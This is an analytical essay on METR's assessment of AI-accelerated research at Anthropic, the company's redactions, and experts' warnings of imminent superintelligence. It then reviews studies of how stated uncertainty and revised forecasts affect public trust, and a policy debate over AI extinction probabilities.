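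The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems in October.

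Amodei's concern depended on a claim that only people inside AI companies could check. His 2023 Senate testimony on biological weapons had the same weakness, because it drew on an unpublished study that he offered to discuss with senators in private briefings. But this time an outside group was already examining the data.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. Four researchers tried to establish whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any increase was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it.

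The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the information it could see. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR's researchers had test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, the volume of code, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed subjects, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

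Two Anthropic researchers helped throughout by collecting and analysing data and commenting on the work. METR believed the two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, but it also means that METR depended on the company it was assessing for the data and some of the analysis.

METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect than it found. Discoveries usually get harder as the easy ones run out, and much of AI's past progress came from using more computing power, which AI researchers can't increase by working faster. Zvi was surprised that so many people, including METR's team, hadn't expected the result. He mentioned that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

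### What doubled

METR's main measure was a combined test score, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Twelve months at the new rate therefore produce as much progress as about 23 months at the old one, with a 95% interval of 18 to 34 months. The figure compares speeds, so it doesn't mean the models are 1.9 times as capable.

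A statistical interval like this doesn't account for the chance that the index is a poor measure of progress. METR's overall judgement was less precise. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

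The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and METR refers to them only by code names. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Zvi accepts that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then continued at its old rate.

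Forecasts depend heavily on which description is right. If there was a single jump, every later milestone arrives earlier by the same number of months. If the rate has doubled, a milestone that was two years away is now one year away, and one that was ten years away is now five. The best evidence for a lasting change comes from a few recent models that no outsider except METR has been able to examine.

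METR warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the comparison, might have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look like an acceleration. If a more typical rate would have been 20% higher than that baseline, the estimated speedup falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also listed reasons why its estimate could be too low. For example, some growth rates showed signs of having risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

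### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from using AI in research, but stressed that this was very uncertain. The public part of its reasoning mostly rules out other causes. METR was confident that the company hadn't begun to scale up training compute faster than before, so that couldn't explain the speed-up. Staff interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR also saw data on staff numbers and on who had contributed which advances, which should help separate the effect of AI from that of a growing team. But Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the current speed-up.

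Elimination works only if the list of possible causes is complete. Epoch AI identified one cause unrelated to AI doing research. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in steps before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. Their arrival can't by itself explain a change at Anthropic in October 2025, because OpenAI had released the first reasoning model a year earlier. But it shows that a new training method can more than double the pace of progress, so METR needed to rule out another such method. That would require details of how Anthropic trains its models, which the company has the strongest commercial reasons to hide.

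METR thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. The 80% therefore applies to October 2026, while the factor of 1.9 describes the whole year before it. AI Futures Project combined the two to get the factor of 1.7 that it used for its new dates. The pace had risen by 90%, and 80% of that is 72%, which gives a factor of 1.72. The result varies widely across the range that METR considered possible.

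| Overall pace compared with before | Factor due to AI if its share is 50% | Factor due to AI if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Both figures in the top row are within the range that Greenblatt had expected. In the bottom row, AI has at least doubled the pace of research by itself. METR's central estimate of 1.7 lies between these extremes, but a forecaster who uses only that figure discards most of the uncertainty.

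### Twelve times as productive

METR told readers not to trust the report's most dramatic number, which came from informal Slack polls of the company's staff. Those who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR called these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. Suppose AI makes coding 12 times as fast, but an employee spends only half her time coding. A week of her old work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of a week, so she works 1.85 times as fast. If she then has to wait for an experiment to finish, the company gains even less.

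People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, a result that a LessWrong commenter recalled from an earlier METR study. The comment was in a thread wunan started about an older Anthropic system card. In that card, heavy users reported a median gain of 2 and a mean above 3, which the commenter found hard to believe.

Ajeya Cotra, who built the Biological Anchors model and now works at METR, thinks reports of a twelvefold speedup may be about right. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more.

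Cotra starts from two sources of progress, computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half the growth, and total growth doubles while computing power grows as before, better methods must now supply three times as much as they used to. If computing power used to supply only a third, better methods must supply two and a half times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

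Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to roughly ten times as much because the easy ideas have run out. She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

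Cotra notes that this fits the twelvefold reports well, and says the true figure could be much higher or lower. I would put little weight on the match. If labour counts for two-thirds of discovery instead of half, tripling the rate takes about five times the labour, and if it counts for one-third, 27 times. More importantly, she assumes that AI caused the doubling in order to calculate how productive it must have made researchers, so the result can't be evidence that METR is right.

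### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The company said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

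Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

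METR admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. It also wrote that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. I think the second admission is more serious, because it means readers can't assume that any competent person who saw the evidence would agree with METR, so others need to see it too.

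Zvi takes METR to be implying that it was allowed to publish only part of its argument, and that the redacted material makes a stronger case. He may be right, but METR had already taken that material into account when it settled on "about twice" and "about 80%". Someone who raises those estimates because of what Anthropic must be hiding is counting the same evidence twice.

### From a doubled pace to warnings of disaster

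METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. It concluded that there was a significant risk that progress would speed up further.

Cotra went much further the next day, calling the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years and writing that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. She had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version, so her warning is an interpretation of the public report alone.

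A short calculation shows how one can get from a doubled pace to a date within a year. Suppose last year's progress made research *r* times as fast, and that each further advance of the same size makes it *r* times faster again. The next advance takes 12/*r* months and the one after that 12/*r*² months. Added together, infinitely many advances take

*T* = 12 / (*r* − 1) months

If *r* is 2, everything happens within 12 months. If *r* is 1.4, it takes two and a half years, and if *r* is 1.1, ten years. Nobody has measured *r*. METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, but thought part of the change had other causes, and one change in pace can't show whether the next advance will have the same effect. Any value above 1 gives infinite progress by a fixed date, as the accelerating curve in AI 2027 did, so that result comes from the assumption, not the data. Cotra presents the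 extrapolation as naive, and her point that ideas get harder to find is a reason to expect *r* to fall over time.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave the starkest warning. Speaking for himself, he saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones quotes him and Cotra together, notes that they are married, and describes a government overthrow by May as an outlier view. Like Amodei's "substantial risk" in 2023, "a reasonable chance" has no number, so nobody can score the forecast.

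Two people who know each other's arguments and are reacting to the same report don't provide two independent pieces of evidence. AI Futures Project, which urged the industry to pause or substantially slow down, wasn't an independent source either, because it used METR's estimate for its new dates. By mid-November a reader could have found several alarmed experts, all drawing heavily on the same partly redacted document.

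The alarm spread to the defence press on 19 November, when Croxton (2026) reported in Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Public admissions of error like the one in the article's title, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, are welcome, but they shouldn't count for more than the evidence that prompted them. Zvi, who changed his own views only slightly, says that people who changed theirs a lot were probably right to do so, but must have been mistaken before.

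Zvi wrote that the companies could choose to stop, or that others could stop them. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and said that members of Congress should want to see the full METR report. A subpoena is much easier to justify than a pause, because it requires only that the speed-up might be real and that legislators can't judge it from what Anthropic has published. A pause is justified only if the speed-up is real, likely to continue and dangerous, and if stopping would help.

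### The sceptics' replies

Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra partly agreed, saying the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

Another objection is that the index covers easily verified tasks, on which models tend to improve fastest. METR listed this among the reasons it might have overestimated the speed-up, and was less certain how far the finding applied to broader, less clearly defined work. According to Naam's figures, agents' reliability on real work at OpenAI had hardly improved since the spring. This gives the objection some support, though the figures come from a different company.

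The best evidence against a general speed-up also came from OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that the company published richer data than METR's report contained, and that on a measure similar to METR's main one, its models' rate of progress had increased only slightly. The increase was small even though many of OpenAI's staff were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day and its researchers found it very valuable.

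If heavy use of AI were enough to double the pace of research, it should have done so at OpenAI as well. Perhaps Anthropic's models are more useful for research, or its staff use them better. The results might also differ because the companies' earlier rates of progress differed. OpenAI was the first to release reasoning models, so its earlier rate may already have included the gain from them, while Anthropic's may have been low for the reasons METR mentioned. In that case, Anthropic's 1.9 would partly reflect catching up. Outsiders can't test these explanations without the evidence that Anthropic removed. OpenAI's result also has a weakness, since the company measured itself.

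Sceptics also point out that recent gains came with large increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. This is a reason to doubt long extrapolations, but it doesn't explain the past year's acceleration, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

### A company that warns, sells and holds the evidence

People suspected Anthropic's motives well before November. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's senior adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark, another of the company's founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was spreading fear to get rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said. The commentator Liron Shapira, cited in the same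 article, accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but considered the company hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while building the technology itself.

Anthropic could be sincere and still have a conflict of interest. When METR's report came out, the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what might be the largest such sale ever. The news that its models were improving twice as fast as before was a warning to regulators, but it also gave investors a reason to buy the shares.

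Anthropic told the public less in its August risk report than it told METR, which doesn't fit the theory that the company exaggerates to frighten people. A company has a reason to hesitate before announcing that it has crossed a threshold it set itself, and this may have affected what Anthropic disclosed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its if-then commitments, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, the company meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from computing power or other inputs.

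Anthropic has gradually come closer to saying that it meets the threshold. In August it said the factor was "not yet" 2. In early November, its filing for the share sale said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. The dispute is hard to settle because the policy compares current progress with the *fastest* earlier rate, while METR thought the earlier rate it used might have been unusually slow. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against the policy.

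Anthropic has reasons both to publicise the speed-up and to play it down, and which are stronger probably depends on the audience. Readers therefore can't safely correct its figures by a fixed amount in either direction. It is more useful to ask what each document was for and what would have happened if its figure had been higher.

METR is the main check on those figures, but it can check them only if Anthropic gives it access. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to their models. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's authors during the project. The author declined, and METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw. No METR employee owned shares in Anthropic at the time, though METR had acknowledged in May that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

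METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic in public. In May it criticised the company's reasoning, and in November it reported that the August document had understated the acceleration. But in both reviews it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from current models was low. Its independence would face a harder test if it had to say that a model already in use was too dangerous, knowing that the company could refuse to invite it back. Laws that require independent audits would reduce this pressure, but until they take effect, the companies decide which reviewers get access.

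The terms of access matter as much as the evaluator's character. Under the October arrangement, the six METR employees working inside Anthropic can publish assessments without the company's approval, and the company can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built. McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the study behind the November report, for which the company could remove anything that wasn't already public. The October terms are a clear improvement, but the exception for details of how models are built could still hide a change in Anthropic's methods, which is one of the most likely causes of the speed-up other than AI.

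## What revision and stated uncertainty do to trust

Forecasters who admit doubt or change a date often worry that people will stop listening to them. Lifland hesitated to put a prominent disclaimer on AI 2027's timelines model partly for this reason, and the headlines of January 2026 suggest that changing a date can also damage a forecaster's credibility. Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether both worries are justified, mostly with official statistics, snow forecasts and COVID-19 projections.

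In this research, "trust" can mean believing a number, trusting its source, supporting a policy or taking action. These outcomes are separate, and an effect on one is weak evidence of an effect on the others. For example, a reader of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace may doubt the factor of two but still consider METR honest and competent. She may support a pause whatever she thinks of the number, and may never act on that support.

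### Ranges and vague hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

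On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when it was given alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a verbal hedge. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The researchers pooled all four online experiments and expressed the changes in trust in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Added to the estimate | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
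|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal hedge | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A drop of 0.55 means about 71% of the people who saw no hedge trusted the number more than the average reader of the hedge did. The equivalent figure for the range is 56%, where 50% would mean no effect. People also thought the number more uncertain after reading the hedge than after seeing the range, so a vague hedge may reduce trust partly because readers imagine a wider range than the real one. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty.

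In the BBC test, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on the unemployment rate. Some had seen the rate given as "3.9%" and others as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much.

These results concern facts about the present, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future. The ranges were also mostly narrow by the standards of AI forecasting. The widest was for a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. That range had no measurable effect on trust when the article also gave the central figure. When the article left out the central figure, or wrote the same uncertainty as "±99,000", trust in the number fell by about a third of a standard deviation. None of these experiments tested a range like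 Lifland's August range of 2027 to 2070 for the automated coder. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later study, notes that earlier findings on very wide ranges conflict and that reactions differ between countries.

Average effects can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

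### When a forecaster changes the number

The psychologists Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn studied how people judge a forecaster who changes position. They asked students to advise schools on whether to close because of snow. The students were supposed to recommend closing if they expected at least six inches, and they earned money for good decisions. In each simulated week, they saw a forecast for Wednesday on Monday and another on Tuesday. They then gave their advice, learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6.

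Burgeno and Joslyn ran three versions of this experiment in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020). Half of the forecasts changed between Monday and Tuesday, usually by two inches, and half of the Tuesday forecasts were wrong. The third and fourth columns below give the loss of trust in standard deviations, and the last two give average trust ratings.

| Experiment | Students | Loss from changing | Loss from being wrong | Trust if changed and right | Trust if unchanged and wrong |
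|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Changing the forecast reduced trust in every experiment, but being wrong reduced it more. A forecaster with new evidence has to choose between the situations in the last two columns. Changing the number was better for trust in the first two experiments and no worse in the third, where the difference could be due to chance. Changing the forecast reduced trust most in the third experiment, perhaps because every change there crossed the six-inch line and so reversed the advice.

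Each fictional weather service either changed its forecasts every week or never did. Burgeno and Joslyn expected distrust of the services that changed their forecasts to grow from week to week, but with one exception it didn't.

The students also became more cautious when a forecast changed. In the second experiment, when the latest forecast was four inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it hadn't. So a revision can reduce trust in a forecast while making people more likely to take precautions.

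Three years later, the same researchers got a different result. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) replaced the invented forecasts with 130 based on a real snowstorm, for which forecasts changed by up to eight inches. Among 398 students, each extra inch of change slightly raised trust, increasing the odds of a higher rating by about 8%. Each inch of error lowered trust, increasing the odds of a lower rating by 15%.

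The researchers suggest that the changes alerted students to uncertainty and so helped them make more cautious decisions. I suspect the design of the 2020 experiments also matters. In those experiments, a changed forecast was no more likely to be right than an unchanged one, so students had no reason to welcome the change. Real revisions usually reflect better information. If this explanation is right, the effect of a revision depends on whether people have learned that revisions improve forecasts.

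Stating probabilities also increased trust only when they were informative. In the 2023 experiment, half of the students were also told the chance of six or more inches of snow, which reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 20%. Similar probabilities made no difference in the first experiment of 2020, but they were useless there because heavy snow fell half the time whether the stated chance was 30% or 60%.

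Disagreement between forecasters seems to do little damage to trust. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn showed 349 students simultaneous forecasts from two services. Disagreement didn't significantly reduce trust in the service under study, whereas an error reduced it from 3.51 to 2.40. The students took both forecasts into account and made more cautious decisions when they disagreed.

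### Warnings that come to nothing

A warning about a possible catastrophe will often look like a false alarm. If a forecaster correctly says there is a 10% chance of disaster, nine times out of ten the disaster will not happen. Officials may then be tempted to warn only when they are more confident.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested that strategy in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, and LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. The researchers analysed the decisions of 354 students who managed road maintenance for 60 simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most students received advice from a computer program, which recommended salting at a different threshold for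 each group.

The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. The missed freezes and total costs below follow from LeClerc's figures. The compliance score measures how much the advice changed students' decisions, with 1.00 meaning that it didn't change them.

| Program advises salting if the chance of freezing is at least | False alarms | Missed freezes | Total cost of following the advice | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
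|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the last program at least as much as any other, though it had no influence on their decisions. It missed most of the freezes and following it would have cost the most, so anyone judging the programs by trust ratings alone would have chosen the worst one.

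Stating the probability worked better than warning less often. Half of the students who got advice also saw the chance of freezing each night. Their average trust was 2.74, against 2.49 for those who saw only the advice, and they complied more and made cheaper decisions. Raising the threshold for a warning from 20% to 30%, without giving probabilities, had no significant effect on trust, compliance or decision quality. However, more than half of the warnings were false alarms in every group, so the experiment can't show how people treat a forecaster who is usually right.

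Studies of real disasters conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. According to LeClerc's review, most people who evacuate unnecessarily before a hurricane will evacuate again, but residents who stay often mention earlier false alarms. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in American counties with more false tornado warnings were less likely to protect themselves. Yet a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict the rate residents perceived, and people disagreed widely about what counted as a false alarm. Studies that ask people about past false alarms may therefore get different results from those that use official records.

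A missed disaster can damage trust for longer than a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) cites the lasting criticism after failures to warn of eruptions at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019. It recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, because people lose patience fastest with alerts they take as yes-or-no predictions.

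### Projections in a political fight

Unlike snow forecasts, COVID-19 projections had political opponents. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments on these projections with more than 6,000 Americans. The experiments varied who commented on the uncertainty of the science and what that person said, then measured trust in science and support for policies based on it.

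Emphasising the uncertainty of projections reduced trust in some contexts. Playing it down could raise support at first, but if the projections were later reversed, that gain could shrink or trust in science could even fall. Criticism from Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism from Republicans, perhaps because people expected it less.

This seems to contradict van der Bles and colleagues, who found that ranges did almost no harm. One difference is that Kreps and Kriner tested projections during an emergency, with politicians commenting on them. Van der Bles and colleagues did test a contested topic, migration, and found that people's prior attitudes didn't change their response to uncertainty. But in that experiment, an article reported the range, and no politician used it to attack the statisticians. Who mentions the uncertainty, and why, may matter more than whether the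 topic is controversial.

People who believe a frightening estimate don't always act on it. In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues gave some of their 3,610 participants in the United States and Britain higher or lower expert estimates of how infectious the virus was. The more infectious people believed it to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance, apparently because they thought they would catch it anyway. An extinction estimate could have a similar effect if people conclude that nothing they do will help.

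### What researchers have tested on AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three experiments with 10,800 people, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout the experiments, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured concern, so they don't show whether people trusted whoever gave the warning.

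Support for regulation seems to depend more on how dangerous people think AI is than on how much they trust institutions. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, while trust in government or technology companies made no clear difference. But this part of the study only compared people's existing attitudes, as did *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which examined Americans' support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. Neither can show what would happen to that support if a forecast moved from 2030 to 2027.

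A search found no experiments that showed people a forecast about AI and then revised it. Applying the weather results to AI is therefore extrapolation, and AI differs from weather in ways that matter here.

The students in Burgeno and Joslyn's study saw up to 130 outcomes, each within minutes of the forecast, so they could learn how good the forecasts were and whether revisions improved them. The public will see only a few AI milestones arrive, years apart, and forecasters will often have changed the milestone in the meantime. With so few outcomes, people can't learn that a revised forecast is usually better, and they may see a revision as indecision.

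Everyone in the snow experiments also agreed on what counted as success, which was whether the snow reached six inches. It is much harder to settle whether AI has reached a milestone such as the superhuman AI researcher, and after a pause people could also dispute whether the warning had been a false alarm or the pause had worked.

The snow experiments measured what Burgeno and Joslyn call calculative trust, which people base on a forecaster's performance. They distinguish it from relational trust, which depends on the forecaster's intentions and goals. AI forecasters have short track records, and many campaign for a pause or work for companies that sell AI, so readers will probably judge their motives more than their accuracy. Giving a range or making a quick correction may do little to increase trust if a reader already thinks the forecaster is trying to frighten her.

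### How to publish and revise a forecast

The evidence supports giving a central estimate with a numerical range. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, this did little harm to trust in the number and none to trust in the source, while a vague statement that the figure might be higher or lower did much more harm. METR came close to giving an estimate in this form in its November report on Anthropic.

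Forecasters should revise a number when the evidence changes, even if they revised it recently. Burgeno and Joslyn's 2020 results suggest that revising will lose forecasters some trust, but no more than keeping a number that turns out to be wrong. Forecasters also shouldn't play down uncertainty to win early support, because Kreps and Kriner found that a later reversal can undo the gain.

A forecaster who warns of a danger should state its probability, and shouldn't hold the warning back until the danger looks likely to avoid a false alarm. In LeClerc's experiment, probabilities improved trust and decisions, while raising the threshold for a warning mostly led to more missed freezes. The contrast between Burgeno and Joslyn's two studies suggests that the probabilities also have to be informative. AI forecasters should therefore publish forecasts on short-term questions as well, so that readers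 can check the forecasters' calibration.

Other sensible practices rest on judgement alone. One is to put any condition, such as "if nobody slows development down", in the same sentence as the predicted date. Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that critics of an influential American model mistook a projection based on certain assumptions for a forecast of what would happen, and that the public therefore missed how dire the projection was. That is a plausible reading of one case, but he didn't test whether clearer wording would have helped.

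It also seems wise for forecasters to show the old and new values for the same milestone side by side and to say how much of the change came from new evidence, a corrected mistake or a different definition. If they withdraw a number, they should leave the old version online, clearly marked, as Nature did with the climate projection. They should keep a year out of the title unless they are confident of it. They should also publish the forecast separately from any call for a pause, so that readers who oppose the pause have less reason to dismiss the number.

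## How laws and decision-makers can weigh forecasts that disagree

A minister who asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction will get several answers, however well forecasters publish their numbers. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament, while AI researchers gave 5% in one survey and 10% in a later one. The minister must decide whether such numbers should influence policy at all and, if so, what to do when they support opposite decisions.

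### The case for ignoring the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a decision-maker faced with conflicting forecasts should disregard them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom for reasons it can't explain to them. If the reason is a probability, somebody has to be able to explain where it came from.

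An insurer can explain its estimate of a driver's accident risk by pointing to past accidents among a reference class of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar. There is no such record for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution instead, but neither is much help in judging whether people could lose control of an AI system.

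A tested theory can sometimes support a forecast of something that has never happened. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. AI has no comparable theory. Models like Cotra's, which start from the brain's computing power, rest on assumptions with much less support. They also estimate when powerful AI might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

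That leaves forecasters' judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether she exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a number below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell from Brier scores which of the two is better.

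That number is so large because they assume the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, about 80,000 are enough. If the events' true probabilities are all spread evenly between 0% and 1%, fewer than 1,000 are enough. A tournament that size would be difficult but possible. However, it would test only whether someone exaggerates the probability of rare events in general. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that skill in forecasting elections carries over to an unprecedented event.

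### The replies

Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, defends giving probabilities for events that can happen only once, because the alternative is vaguer language. "Unlikely" can mean 5% or 25%, which may call for different plans. He adds that a probability doesn't have to show how much evidence supports it. Someone can give 50% both for a fair coin and for a process she knows nothing about, and others can ask her how much evidence she has.

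Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this, but they object that extinction estimates have very little evidence behind them. Alexander's argument therefore supports stating probabilities, but not any particular estimate of extinction.

A government that refuses to act because the estimates are unreliable is still assuming a probability, since it behaves as if the risk were too low to justify acting. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also a forecast, and no reference class or tested theory supports it.

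Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, so they don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. Placing the burden there is a defensible principle of government, but it only settles who has to make the case. The risk may still be high even if nobody has proved it. I think they are right that officials shouldn't treat 0.38% or 5% as a measurement. But officials still need a rough idea of the risk, even if they never write down a number.

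They still want governments to consider some forecasts. They consider forecasts of AI milestones more useful because forecasters can build a track record on them. They also favour policies that would help even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

### A worked pause

Suppose that a pause in training the most powerful models would do 1 unit of harm, including all the benefits people would lose, that a catastrophe would do 100, and that the pause would halve the risk of catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe without a pause is *p*, the pause prevents an expected harm of 0.5 × 100 × *p*, which is more than the harm it does whenever *p* is above 2%.

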